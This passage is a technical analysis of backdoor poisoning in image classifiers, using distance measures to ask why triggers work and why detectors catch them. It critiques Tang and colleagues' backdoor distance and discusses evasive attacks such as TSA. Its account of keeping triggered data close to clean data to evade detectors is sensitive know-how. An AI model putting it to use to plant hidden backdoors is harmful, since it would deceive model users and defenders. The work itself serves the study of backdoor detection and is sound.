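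The first factor on the right is 2 + m²/2. The second factor is at most ∫|q − p| = 2·TV. Rearranging gives the bound. When m = 10, TV is at least 0.96 whatever the data look like.

A small m does not guarantee a small TV. For example, a pixel might be 0 (fully dark) in half of the clean images and 1 (fully bright) in the rest, with a trigger that adds 0.01 to it. The pixel's standard deviation is 0.5, so m is 0.02, and the Gaussian formula gives a TV of 0.008. The true TV is 1, because the triggered values, 0.01 and 1.01, never occur at that pixel in clean images.

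In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a measure of separation that also needs no Gaussian assumption. They find the projection that maximizes the ratio of the squared difference in means to the sum of the two variances. For a constant trigger, the maximum ratio is m²/2. They also explain that m is hard to measure on real images because it requires inverting an estimated covariance, which magnifies errors in the low-variance directions that contribute most to m. With 3,072 or fewer CIFAR-10 images, the estimated covariance has no inverse.

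Some detectors use a related quantity, the Mahalanobis distance of a single input from the clean average. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes a test that applies this score to a network's representations. The score is much weaker evidence than one might expect from m. For Gaussian data in d dimensions, the squared score of a clean input averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d), and the trigger adds m² on average. With d = 512 and m = 4, the trigger adds 16 to a score whose standard deviation is 32. An observer who knew η could separate the same inputs with 98% accuracy, which is the limit set by TV, but a defender usually doesn't know the trigger.

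Triggers that vary from image to image can change the covariance as well as the mean. Blending a fixed picture into every image at 10% strength multiplies the original image by 0.9, so it shrinks all the variation in the data by a tenth. Devroye and colleagues give a closed form for H between any two Gaussians, and in it the shrinkage alone contributes a factor of (2c/(1 + c²))^(d/2) to 1 − H², with c = 0.9. If the data vary in 30 dimensions, H² is at least 0.08. In 3,072 dimensions it is at least 0.9998, even if the blended picture is simply the average image. Each dimension carries almost no evidence, but there are thousands of them. (Real photographs differ a good deal in contrast from one to the next, so the Gaussian model exaggerates how clearly the shrinkage shows.)

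TV has no known closed form when the covariances differ. Devroye and colleagues bound it within constant factors, but the upper bound is 900 times the lower one. *Approximating the Total Variation Distance between Gaussians* (Bhattacharyya, Feng and Srivastava, 2025) gives an algorithm that computes it to any chosen relative accuracy in time polynomial in the dimension.

### What the poison rate does to the overlap

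Mixing multiplies every difference in probability by ρ, so

TV(P,M) = ρ·TV(P,Q)

exactly. At a poison rate of 1%, the trigger along the narrow axis gives 0.0052 and the one along the wide axis gives 0.0023. The same formula holds when P, Q and M include labels, so the error rate of a fixed model cannot differ by more than ρ between clean data and the mixture. As with the Wasserstein bound, this guarantee doesn't extend to a model trained on M.

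Hellinger distance has no single scaling rule. If P and Q do not overlap, the density of M is (1−ρ)p wherever clean inputs occur, so ∫√(p·(1−ρ)p) = √(1−ρ) and

H²(P,M) = 1 − √(1−ρ) ≈ ρ/2.

The approximation is accurate when ρ is small. At ρ = 1%, the exact value is 0.00501. At ρ = 50%, the exact value is 0.29, while the approximation gives 0.25. The exact value is also an upper bound for every trigger, because the density of M is never below (1−ρ)p.

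When P and Q overlap strongly, the answer involves the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(Q‖P) = ∫(q − p)²/p,

which is the average over clean inputs of the squared relative difference between the densities. It is infinite if Q gives any probability to inputs that never occur under P. Write the density of M as p(1 + u), with u = ρ(q/p − 1). For small u, √(1 + u) is close to 1 + u/2 − u²/8. The average of u over clean inputs is zero, which leaves

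H²(P,M) ≈ ρ²χ²(Q‖P)/8.

This requires ρ·q/p to be small on the inputs that contribute most to the χ² integral, which is a stricter condition than being small on typical clean inputs. For a shifted Gaussian, χ²(Q‖P) = exp(m²) − 1, and most of the integral comes from inputs where q/p is around exp(3m²/2), so ρ·exp(3m²/2) should be well below 1.

With ρ = 1%, that quantity is 0.02 for the trigger along the wide axis, and the approximation, 4.9 × 10⁻⁶, is accurate to within 1%. Along the narrow axis the quantity is 0.2, and the approximation gives 8.0 × 10⁻⁵, while numerical integration gives 6.8 × 10⁻⁵. At m = 4 the approximation fails completely, giving an H² above 100.

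If an attacker cuts the poison rate tenfold, TV(P,M) falls tenfold for any trigger. H²(P,M) falls about tenfold if the clean and triggered distributions don't overlap, but a hundredfold if they overlap strongly. This difference matters when inspecting a large training set, because the evidence in n independent examples depends on n·H².

Two poisoned training sets show the difference. In the first, the attacker poisons 1% of the images by brightening a pixel that is always dark in clean images. In the second, the attacker poisons 2% by brightening a pixel that is already bright in half of the clean images. The share of images with that pixel bright rises from 0% to 1% in the first set and from 50% to 51% in the second, so the TV for that pixel is 0.01 in both. But H² is 0.005 in the first and 0.00005 in the second. One image with the pixel bright is enough to reveal the first trigger, while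 detecting the second takes thousands of images.

### Estimating the overlap with a classifier

Computing TV directly between two finite samples of continuous data is useless. The samples share no points, so the result is always 1, even if both are clean. The usual approach is to train a classifier to tell clean inputs from triggered ones and measure its accuracy on equal numbers of new examples of each.

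Let A be the set of inputs that the classifier flags as triggered. Its accuracy a is the average of 1 − P(A) and Q(A), so

2a − 1 = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P,Q).

*Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves this bound for any classifier, and *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) adds that the bound falls below the true TV by exactly twice the classifier's excess error over the best possible classifier. For the trigger along the narrow axis, where the best possible accuracy is 76%, a classifier with 70% accuracy would show only that TV is at least 0.40, which is 0.12 below the true value.

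High accuracy therefore demonstrates separation, but accuracy near 50% is hard to interpret because the distributions may overlap or the classifier may be poor. A network that receives blurred digits, for example, could easily miss the corner pixel. The test examples must be new because a network can memorise its training set and score 100% on it even when P and Q are identical. Chance also affects the measured accuracy. If accuracy is 76% on 1,000 test images, a 95% lower confidence limit is about 74%, which supports a TV of at least 0.48 rather than 0.52. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) constructs bounds that hold with a chosen probability, including for samples of unequal size.

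A backdoored model is itself a classifier of this kind. The patch attack of Tajalli and colleagues, at 0.3% poisoning, has a 100% success rate and 94.7% clean accuracy. With ten equally common classes, the model can have given the target label to at most 5.9% of the clean images from the other nine. It gives that label to triggered images from those classes with probability 1 and to clean ones with probability at most 0.059, so the TV between the clean and triggered distributions for those classes is at least 0.94. Whether or not the trigger is visible, if an attack nearly always succeeds and the model is nearly always right about clean inputs, P and Q must be almost disjoint outside the target class.

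The classifier's probabilities can also yield an estimate instead of a bound. *To Split or Not to Split* (2020) does this for differences between demographic groups, using a small network with 100 hidden neurons. Translated to backdoors, the procedure is:

1. Train a network to output s(x), the probability that x is triggered.
2. Convert this into an estimate of q/p, namely r(x) = s(x)/(1 − s(x)), multiplied by the number of clean training examples over the number of triggered ones.
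3. Average max(0, 1 − r(x)) over clean inputs to estimate TV.

The same ratio gives the other distances. One minus the average of √r(x) estimates H², and the average of (r(x) − 1)² estimates χ²(Q‖P). All of these estimates can be too high or too low. An overconfident network, for example, exaggerates the separation. The χ² estimate is the least stable because a few large ratios can dominate the average.

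All of this assumes a labelled sample of triggered inputs. A defender with only clean data and a suspect training set has to separate P from M, and the best possible accuracy is (1 + ρ)/2. At ρ = 1% that is 50.5%, and accuracy measured on 10,000 test examples has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

### Which measures the backdoor papers use

The Hellinger results above follow from standard facts about the distance. There seems to be no published Hellinger bound specific to backdoors. Papers on backdoors mostly use TV, Mahalanobis length or ℋ-divergence. ℋ-divergence restricts the events in the definition of TV to those that a given class of classifiers can flag.

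The closest Hellinger results concern data shifts in general. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) bounds a model's worst expected loss over all distributions within a given Hellinger distance of P, using only the mean and variance of its loss on P. The bound requires a bounded loss but applies to any model, whereas comparable Wasserstein guarantees require the model to respond smoothly to its inputs. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) uses Hellinger distance in a similar way to certify fairness, and extends its results to TV using the inequality H² ≤ TV ≤ √2·H. For a backdoor with H(P,Q) near 1, the first paper's bound gives almost no information about the loss on triggered inputs, since nearly any distribution is within that distance of P.

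The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoored models, breaks down the TV between a model's ordinary task and its backdoored one into contributing factors. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses TV to derive a lower bound on an attack's success rate. The attacker cannot alter any training image, and only relabels images that already share some natural feature, such as a background colour. At test time, a generative network adds that feature to other images.

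The bound compares the triggered test images with the relabelled training images, or more exactly with the distribution they come from. Let δ be the probability that the trained model fails to give the target label on that distribution, and let ε be the TV between it and the triggered test images. Then

attack success rate ≥ 1 − δ − ε,

because no event, including "the model gives the target label", can differ in probability by more than ε between the two. With δ = 1% and ε = 5%, the attack succeeds at least 94% of the time. Here a small TV helps the attacker, since it means that the trigger at test time matches what the model learned.

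Xu and colleagues report a success rate of 97.9% on CIFAR-10, with a loss of clean accuracy under 1%, but they treat the match between the two distributions as approximate and test the attack empirically. Applied to pixels, the bound probably explains little of that success rate. Generated images often carry faint artefacts that real ones lack, and a consistent artefact pushes ε towards 1 even if the model doesn't use it. The bound also holds when ε is measured on the model's representations, where ε can be much smaller.

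## Backdoor distance: comparing inputs and labels together

The attack of Xu and colleagues changes the labels of some training images but not the images themselves. The clean and poisoned training sets therefore have the same inputs, and any distance between their input distributions is zero. To measure the change, we have to compare inputs and labels together. If the attacker gives wrong labels to 1% of the images, the total variation distance over input-label pairs is 0.01.

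*Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a distance of this kind, uses it to compare six attacks, and tests whether it predicts detection. From here on, P is the distribution of clean inputs with their labels.

### The clean task and the backdoored task

Tang and colleagues treat a task as a joint distribution of inputs and labels. The clean task is P. The backdoored task, written M′ here, also contains triggered inputs, with the labels the attacker wants the model to give them.

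Building M′ first requires the set of clean inputs on which the backdoor works, called the backdoor region B. An input x is in B if the backdoored model assigns its triggered version T(x) to the target class, while a benign model assigns neither x nor T(x) to that class. If the benign model were allowed to assign T(x) to the target class, a trivial "trigger" could swap each image for a genuine picture of that class, and every accurate model would count as backdoored.

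Let T(B) be the set of triggered versions of the inputs in B. The construction has three steps:

1. Outside T(B), keep the probabilities of P.
2. Inside T(B), give each triggered input β times the probability of the clean input it came from.
3. Divide everything by Z = 1 − P(T(B)) + βP(B), so that the total is 1.

For an attack that relabels its poisoned images, M′ is almost exactly the poisoned mixture M, with poison rate ρ = βP(B)/Z. In the CIFAR-10 comparison below, the trigger works on one source class out of ten, so P(B) is about 0.1. At β = 0.1 the attacker adds 500 triggered images to the 5,000 in that class, and ρ is about 0.0099. (Tang and colleagues call β/(1+β) the poisoning rate. That is 9% here, because it is the triggered share of the source class and not of the whole training set.)

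M and M′ differ in a clean-label attack. The poisoned training images have correct labels, but M′ pairs triggered images from other classes with the target label, because the backdoored model assigns them that label.

### Total variation under another name

The distance between the two tasks is

d(P,M′) = the largest value of E_P h − E_M′ h over all functions h from input-label pairs to [0,1].

Tang and colleagues call this distance d_ℋ-W1, after ℋ-divergence and the Wasserstein distance W₁, and present it as covering both. It equals total variation (TV) distance, because the best h is 1 wherever P has the higher density and 0 elsewhere, which selects the same event that gives TV. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, give the same formula for TV with functions between −1 and 1 and a factor of ½.

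The ℋ comes from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), which studies how well a classifier trained on one source of data, such as one group's email, will do on another. For a class ℋ of classifiers, they define the ℋ-divergence as twice the largest difference between the two sources in the probability of an event that some classifier in ℋ can flag. They restrict the events because nobody can estimate TV accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and because TV also counts events that no classifier in ℋ could pick out.

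With a restricted class, estimation becomes possible. Let v be the VC dimension of ℋ, a measure of its flexibility, which is k + 1 for linear classifiers on k numbers. With n samples from each distribution, the true ℋ-divergence exceeds the estimate by at most

4√((v·ln(2n) + ln(2/δ))/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For linear classifiers on ten numbers, 50,000 samples of each kind and δ = 5%, this margin is 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 2. For linear classifiers on the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image it is 3.4, which is more than the whole scale.

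Tang and colleagues let ℋ contain every function. Half the ℋ-divergence then equals TV, as they point out, but the estimation guarantee no longer holds. They suggest training a neural network to approximate the best h, which would give a lower bound on the distance. In their experiments, they use a formula instead.

Backdoor distance does not involve Hellinger distance, which Gibbs and Su, like many statisticians, write as d_H. Confusing the two would change the numbers considerably. For a trigger that never occurs in clean data, at ρ = 0.0099, the total variation distance TV(P,M) is 0.0099 and the Hellinger distance H(P,M) is 0.070.

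Tang and colleagues' claim that the Wasserstein distance W₁ never exceeds d when pixel values run from 0 to 1 is wrong as stated. Their proof assumes that a 1-Lipschitz function on such images can be confined to values between 0 and 1, but it can vary by as much as D, the largest distance between two images, which is √n for n pixel values. The correct inequality is still W₁ ≤ D·TV, which matches theirs only if the inputs are rescaled to make D equal to 1. For example, with a constant trigger of length 2.37 at ρ = 0.0099, W₁(P,M) is 0.023, while TV(P,M) cannot exceed 0.0099.

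### Only triggered inputs count

When Z is at least 1, the distance reduces to a sum over triggered inputs:

d(P,M′) = ∫ max(m′ − p, 0) over triggered inputs and all labels,

where m′ and p are the densities of M′ and P. TV always equals the total amount by which one distribution exceeds the other. Outside T(B), M′ is just P divided by Z, so it never exceeds P there. The condition Z ≥ 1 means that triggered inputs are at least as common in the backdoored task as in clean data, which is true of any ordinary attack.

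Tang and colleagues then bound the distance using three quantities:

- β sets how often triggered inputs appear in the backdoored task.
- κ = P(B)/P(T(B)) is how much rarer triggered inputs are than their clean versions in clean data. It is infinite for a trigger that clean data never contain.
- S is how far the outputs change. More exactly, it is the TV between M′ and P when both are restricted to triggered inputs.

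For β between 1/κ and 1, they state that

(β/Z − (1−S)/κ)·P(B) ≤ d(P,M′) ≤ (β/Z)·P(B).

The upper bound is correct, because M′ gives triggered inputs a total probability of βP(B)/Z and the excess cannot be larger than that. The lower bound is false. Suppose triggered inputs have total probability w in clean data, always with the source label, and 2w in M′, with the target label 60% of the time. On the target label, M′ has probability 1.2w and P has 0. On the source label, M′ has 0.8w and P has w. The excess is therefore 1.2w, which is less than the stated bound of 2w − 0.4w = 1.6w, since S is 0.6. The mistake is in a supporting lemma, which uses an inequality that fails wherever P is larger than M′ after the restriction to triggered inputs.

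Two weaker bounds do hold:

d(P,M′) ≥ (β/Z − 1/κ)·P(B) and d(P,M′) ≥ (β/Z)·S·P(B).

The first is the difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to one event, "the input carries the trigger", and TV is always at least that large. For the second, we scale P up on the triggered inputs until its total there matches that of M′. This can only reduce the excess of M′ over P, and the remaining excess is exactly (β/Z)·S·P(B).

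The qualitative conclusion of Tang and colleagues still holds after the correction. If κ is large, the first bound keeps the distance near its maximum whatever the model does. If S is near 1, the second bound keeps it there. An attacker who wants a small distance for a given β has to lower both κ and S.

For the *BadNets* patch on CIFAR-10, Tang and colleagues report ln κ = 5.98, so κ is about 395. With P(B) = 0.1 and β = 0.1, triggered inputs have probability 0.1/395, or 0.00025, in clean data. Z is 1.0097, so their probability under M′ is 0.01/1.0097, or 0.0099. The distance therefore lies between 0.0097 and 0.0099. It is small even though the patch is obvious, because the distance compares P with a mixture that is 99% clean.

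### Six attacks on one scale

To compare attacks, Tang and colleagues divide the distance by βP(B), which removes the poison rate. Since TV(P,M) = ρ·TV(P,Q), the normalised distance of a relabelling attack is within about 1% of the TV between clean and triggered data with labels included.

They trained models on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets patch and four other published attacks. SIG is a clean-label attack that overlays faint waves on images. The Wasserstein Backdoor of Doan and colleagues keeps the representations of triggered images close to those of clean ones. The Composite Backdoor mixes two ordinary images into one, and the Input-Aware Backdoor generates a different trigger for each image. They also used a sixth attack, TSA, which they designed to keep the backdoor distance small.

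The last column of the table is the first corrected bound, (1/Z − 1/(κβ)), computed from the reported κ. The distances are for 500 poisoned images.

| Attack | Success, 500 poisoned images | Success, 25 poisoned images | Trigger length | ln κ | Normalised distance | Least value that κ allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.97% | 38.85% | 2.37 | 5.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| SIG | 98.10% | 9.88% | 2.72 | 6.05 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
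| Wasserstein Backdoor | 83.38% | 7.69% | 2.86 | 4.01 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Composite | 86.69% | 45.92% | 17.37 | 17.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Input-Aware | 98.09% | 20.13% | 5.96 | 10.72 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| TSA | 99.85% | 79.07% | 3.13 | 3.07 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

The *BadNets* patch moves images the least of the six, but its normalised distance is almost the maximum. TSA moves them further but has the smallest normalised distance. Correct training labels don't help the attacker on this measure, since SIG scores the same as the patch. Tang and colleagues explain that changing how the backdoor gets into the model changes neither κ nor S.

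TSA can succeed on 99.85% of triggered images with such a small change because it uses triggered images that lie close to the benign model's decision boundary. S limits how much the average probability of the target label can rise on triggered inputs, but the predicted label changes as soon as the target becomes the most probable class. If a benign model gives a triggered image 60% for the source class and 40% for the target, a backdoored model only has to shift a little over 10 points from the source to the target to change the prediction.

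The drawback is that the backdoored model is unsure of its answers on triggered images, so a defender could refuse to act on uncertain predictions. Tang and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. Rejecting every prediction with a confidence of 0.8 or less cut a benign model's accuracy from 99.35% to 98.61%. They consider that loss too large, since 98.61% is 11 standard deviations below the average accuracy of 200 benign models. Some users might well accept losing 0.7 points, though the loss would be larger on a harder task.

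### Distances below their own minimum

Two rows of the table contain distances that are impossibly small given their κ values. With the reported κ of 55 for the Wasserstein Backdoor, triggered inputs have a probability of 0.0018 under the clean distribution and 0.0099 under M′. The two distributions therefore differ by at least 0.0081 on that event, so the normalised distance must be at least 0.81, but Tang and colleagues report 0.67. For TSA, κ is 22, the minimum is 0.53 and the reported value is 0.37. The Wasserstein Backdoor has the same problem at β = 0.05, where the minimum is 0.63 and the paper's table has 0.49.

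Sampling error in the models' outputs cannot be the cause. For each triggered image, the formula that Tang and colleagues use adds up

max((β/Z)·g_b − (1/κ)·g_P, 0)

over the labels, where g_b and g_P are the probabilities that the backdoored and benign models give to a label. Each model's probabilities sum to 1, so the total is at least β/Z − 1/κ for every image, whatever the models output.

The reported distances must therefore have been computed with smaller values of κ than the table shows, at most 31 for the Wasserstein Backdoor and 16 for TSA. One innocent explanation is that κ varied between runs and the table gives the average of ln κ. The average of 1/κ would then be higher than the table suggests, and the minimum would be lower. But to explain the whole difference, ln κ would need a standard deviation of roughly 1 between runs, which is a factor of 2.7 in κ, so κ would still be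 poorly determined.

That is unsurprising given how they estimate κ. They multiply a ratio of densities by a ratio of volumes. For the densities, they use a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns random Gaussian noise into realistic images. They run it backwards to find the noise behind a given image, and take the Gaussian density of that noise as the density of the image. This omits the correction for how much the network stretches or compresses space around each point. The GAN may also be unable to produce a photograph with a patch on it, in which case the recovered noise belongs to some other image. They estimate the averages from only 100 clean and 100 triggered images.

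The volume estimates are worse. Tang and colleagues start from 32 images in each region, measure the distance to the region's boundary in 256 directions, and use the ratio of the average distances as the ratio of the volumes. But volume in n dimensions grows as the nth power of distance. In 3,072 dimensions, a region that extends 1% further in every direction has about 10¹³ times the volume, which would add 31 to ln κ, while the values of ln κ in the table only run from 3 to 18.

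κ could be estimated more simply by counting images. For the volume estimate, Tang and colleagues treat an image as triggered if the benign model assigns it to the source class and the backdoored model assigns it to the target class. On that definition, 1/κ is roughly the share of clean source-class images on which the two models disagree in this way. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so the reported κ values imply about 46 such disagreements for TSA and two or three for *BadNets*. Anyone with the two models could check these counts.

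### Does the distance predict detection?

Tang and colleagues trained 200 benign models on each of four datasets: CIFAR-10, German traffic signs, ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) and VGGFace2 (faces). For each dataset and attack, they also trained 200 backdoored models with β = 0.1 and randomly chosen source and target classes, for a total of 800 benign and 4,800 backdoored models. They then tested how well six detectors could tell the two kinds apart, where guessing would be right half the time. K-ARM and MNTD examine a model's outputs, ABS and TND look for shortcuts inside it, and SCAn and AC check whether the representations of one class split into two groups.

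The results on CIFAR-10, to the nearest percent, were:

| Attack | K-ARM | MNTD | ABS | TND | SCAn | AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| SIG | 62 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Wasserstein Backdoor | 80 | 86 | 60 | 67 | 70 | 60 |
| Composite | 57 | 100 | 63 | 74 | 95 | 90 |
| Input-Aware | 80 | 98 | 59 | 53 | 74 | 66 |
| TSA | 59 | 51 | 51 | 49 | 63 | 55 |

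The distance doesn't predict how an individual detector will do. K-ARM did slightly worse against the Composite Backdoor, which has a normalised distance of 1.00, than against TSA, which has one of 0.37. Tang and colleagues therefore define detectability as the accuracy of the best of the six detectors, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. On CIFAR-10, detectability is 0.27 for TSA, 0.72 for the Wasserstein Backdoor and at least 0.97 for the other attacks. Over all 24 combinations of attack and dataset, the correlation between detectability and normalised distance is 0.978.

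That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the 24 points form three clusters. Sixteen have distances above 0.9, and among these the correlation is only about 0.3. Four Wasserstein Backdoor points lie near 0.65 and four TSA points near 0.38. The overall correlation shows only that the three groups fall in the same order on both scales. The two lower clusters also belong to the attacks whose CIFAR-10 distances are impossibly small. Raising those distances to their minimums, 0.81 for Wasserstein Backdoor and 0.53 for TSA, would preserve the order but undermine the further claim that detectability roughly equals distance, since TSA's detectability on CIFAR-10 is only 0.27.

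A follow-up experiment is a better test because it varies the distance within one attack. Tang and colleagues trained TSA models on CIFAR-10 at nine settings of the target distance, with 200 models at each, and ran K-ARM and SCAn on them. Detectability rose with the measured distance (correlation 0.980). This is good evidence that the two are correlated for TSA, but it comes from only nine points, one attack and one dataset, and any two quantities that both rise steadily will correlate strongly. The setting also controls how confidently the backdoored model predicts the target label, which could affect the detectors directly.

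Detection tracks the normalised distance rather than the raw one. If the reported figures are right, the raw distance on CIFAR-10 is 0.0098 for *BadNets* and 0.0037 for TSA. A TV of 0.0098 means that nobody could tell which task a single random example came from with more than 50.5% accuracy. Yet five of the six detectors identified the *BadNets* models perfectly. A detector with access to the model can search for inputs on which the model misbehaves, so it hardly matters how rare those inputs are in the training data.

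Tang and colleagues also offer three theoretical results, one for each kind of detector, but these support the experiments less than the researchers suggest. All three assume β = 1/κ, the value at which triggered inputs are equally common in the backdoored task and in clean data. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, β is about twice that value for TSA and 40 times that value for *BadNets*.

Under that assumption, the result on outputs correctly bounds the average rise in the target label's probability by S. The result on weights is a lower bound on how far the backdoored model's weights are from a benign model's. A small backdoor distance makes this bound small, but it doesn't force the weights to be close. The result on representations bounds a statistical test that compares two group averages, but it relies on the faulty inequality between W₁ and d. That inequality fails for two Gaussian distributions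 whose means are 10 apart, because their W₁ is 10 and d can never exceed 1.

### The TrojAI version

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, restates the theory. It explicitly identifies the quantity as total variation distance, calls it "task distance", and writes Δ instead of S. It also relaxes the conditions, requiring only that κβ is at least 1. The lower bound is unchanged, so the counterexample applies here too.

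Tang and colleagues use β for the attacker's choice of how much poison to add, while Reese and colleagues treat it as a bias in the trained model, which was trained on so many triggered inputs that it overestimates how common they are. Reese and colleagues formally define β as the probability of triggered inputs in the backdoored task divided by P(B), which equals Tang and colleagues' β divided by Z. For *BadNets* at β = 0.1, the two values differ by 1%.

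The extension covers backdoors that a model has learned imperfectly. The original theory assumes that the backdoored and benign models disagree only on triggered inputs. Reese and colleagues replace T(B) with the set of all inputs on which the two models disagree, and the theorem keeps the same form. This set includes what they call side-effect inputs, which carry no trigger but still get different answers from the two models. β grows with the number of side-effect inputs. The report's account of the theory includes no measurements of these effects.

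They also consider triggers that are similar but not identical to the original. If these altered triggers still work, the backdoor covers more inputs, so P(B) grows and the raw distance can grow with it. The normalised distance divides by P(B), so it would not reflect that growth, even though a defender would have more ways to set off the backdoor.

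## Why separation from clean data makes an attack work

Four of the six attacks that Tang and colleagues measured have a normalised distance close to 1, so their triggered data lie almost entirely outside the clean data. This separation makes the attacks easier to detect, but it also helps them work. If no input could have come from both distributions, a flexible enough model can give the usual answers on clean inputs and the attacker's answer on triggered ones. Where the distributions overlap, the same input can have conflicting labels in the training data, and the model can't fit both.

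Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and the attacker's target is 0. Let f_P(x) be the probability that a clean input x has label 1. Let w(x) be the probability that an input x, drawn from the poisoned mixture M, carries the trigger:

w(x) = ρq(x) / ((1−ρ)p(x) + ρq(x)).

Every triggered example has label 0, so the best possible prediction for data from M is

f_M(x) = (1 − w(x))·f_P(x).

If the clean and triggered distributions don't overlap, w is 0 on clean inputs and 1 on triggered ones. The model then keeps its clean answers and gives the target label to every input with a trigger. But at an input that is equally likely under P and Q, with ρ = 1%, w is only 0.01, so the trigger barely changes the model's answer.

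### Room to memorise

Manoj and Blum's *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) defines a measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is, called memorization capacity. Suppose the true classifier h labels clean inputs correctly. The capacity is the largest k for which there are k non-overlapping sets of inputs such that, for every way of labeling the sets, the class contains a classifier that gives those labels and still agrees with h on clean data with probability 1.

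For a backdoor, they count only sets that a permitted trigger can produce from inputs outside the target class. They also require that the trigger leaves an input's true label unchanged and that the learner picks a classifier with the fewest training errors. Under those conditions, a backdoor is possible if and only if the capacity is at least 1. The attacker needs on the order of (v + ln(1/δ))/ε poisoned examples, where v is the VC dimension of the class of classifiers, ε is the failure rate the attacker tolerates and δ is the chance that the attack's failure rate exceeds ε. This number doesn't depend on how much clean data the learner has.

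The definition implies that the total variation distance between clean data and triggered inputs from outside the target class is 1. If the hypothesis class can give a set either label without ever disagreeing with h on clean data, clean inputs must fall in that set with probability zero. Triggered inputs from outside the target class always fall in it, so H is also 1.

But separation alone is not enough. Manoj and Blum consider linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, with clean data spread over a whole convex region, and in this case the capacity is zero. Even if a trigger turned every image into a single image that has probability zero under the clean distribution, the attack would fail, because a linear classifier's prediction cannot change at one point without also changing nearby.

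Linear classifiers become vulnerable when clean data leave some directions unused. If the inputs have d coordinates but clean data occupy only an s-dimensional subspace, the capacity is at least d − s, and the attacker can add a constant trigger perpendicular to the subspace. Manoj and Blum prove that an attacker who doesn't know the subspace can pick a random direction, which works with high probability once d is at least of order s·ln(s)/γ², where γ is the margin, the least distance from clean inputs to the true boundary.

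### Distant data leave old predictions alone

Even if a model has enough capacity to represent a suitable classifier, training may not end up near it. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose in *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis* that adding a new dataset barely changes a model's predictions on the original data if the two datasets are far apart. They base this on a theoretical study of kernel methods, which predict from nearby training examples, and extend it to neural networks as a hypothesis. Their experiments with recent attacks on standard image datasets support the hypothesis.

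Kernel smoothing, the simplest such method, predicts the label at x by taking a weighted average of the training labels. With a Gaussian kernel, an example r bandwidths from x gets weight exp(−r²/2). If clean examples have total weight A at x and triggered examples have total weight B, adding the triggered examples changes the prediction by at most B/(A + B). If 500 triggered examples are each five bandwidths from x, their total weight is about 0.002, compared with 1 for a single clean example at x.

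Distance here is Euclidean, measured in units of the bandwidth. A tiny trigger can therefore raise H to 1 while the triggered data stay "near" the clean data for a learner with a wide bandwidth. Wang and colleagues describe the hypothesis as favouring triggered data that are far from the clean data in a probabilistic sense. The two measures of distance agree only if the learner can distinguish the triggered data from the clean data.

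### From overlap to error

Wang and colleagues turn the intuition into bounds for constant triggers when the attacker poisons inputs from both classes. They assume that each class's density never rises along a line leading away from the class mean, as is true of a Gaussian, and that the loss is reasonably smooth and grows with the error. Absolute error, |prediction − correct probability|, meets the conditions on the loss and gives the simplest version of the results.

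Let r_M be the average error of the trained model on the poisoned mixture, compared with the ideal prediction f_M. Let r_P be its average error on clean inputs, compared with f_P, and r_Q its average error on triggered inputs, where the correct answer for the attacker is 0. The argument has three steps:

1. Clean inputs make up a share 1−ρ of M, so the model's average distance from f_M on clean inputs is at most r_M/(1−ρ). On triggered inputs it is at most r_M/ρ.
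2. Even f_M itself is wrong where P and Q overlap. Add its average error, which is b_P = E_P|f_M − f_P| on clean inputs and b_Q = E_Q f_M on triggered inputs.
3. Bound b_P and b_Q by the tails of the clean data along the trigger direction. An input in the overlap is either unusually far from its class mean or started unusually far out before the trigger moved it.

For each class, take the probability that a clean input lies at least ‖η‖/4 from the class mean, measured along η. Let h be the larger of the two. The upper bounds are

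r_P ≤ (r_M + h)/(1−ρ) and r_Q ≤ (r_M + h)/ρ.

They require ‖η‖ to be at least four times the component of μ₁ − μ₀ along η, where μ₀ and μ₁ are the class means. (The lemma behind them needs the absolute value of that component. The bounds survive without it, because the proof uses only one of the two tails.)

At ρ = 1% the factors are 1.01 on the clean side and 100 on the triggered side. That lopsidedness is real, because the definitions of b_P and b_Q give an exact identity,

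(1−ρ)·b_P = ρ·b_Q.

When 1% of the training data is poisoned, overlap between the clean and triggered distributions harms predictions on triggered inputs 99 times as much as predictions on clean ones. A trigger that separates the two distributions poorly therefore mostly results in a backdoor that doesn't activate.

The lower bounds use g, the smallest density of class 1 within a fixed distance of the point μ₁ − η:

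r_P ≥ ρC₁g − C₂r_M and r_Q ≥ (1−ρ)C₁g − C₂r_M,

with constants that Wang and colleagues leave unspecified. Raising ρ raises the lower bound for clean inputs and reduces the one for triggered inputs, so the trade-off appears on both sides.

Hellinger distance gives a shorter route to step 3. The sum (1−ρ)p + ρq is never less than 2√(ρ(1−ρ)pq), by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Substituting this into b_P and b_Q gives

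b_P ≤ ½√(ρ/(1−ρ))·(1−H²) and b_Q ≤ ½√((1−ρ)/ρ)·(1−H²).

These bounds hold for any trigger, constant or not, as long as the attacker labels every triggered example with the target. They require no assumptions about the shape of the clean data or the distance between the classes. At ρ = 1%, b_Q is at most about 5(1−H²), so H² = 0.998 keeps it to about 1% or less.

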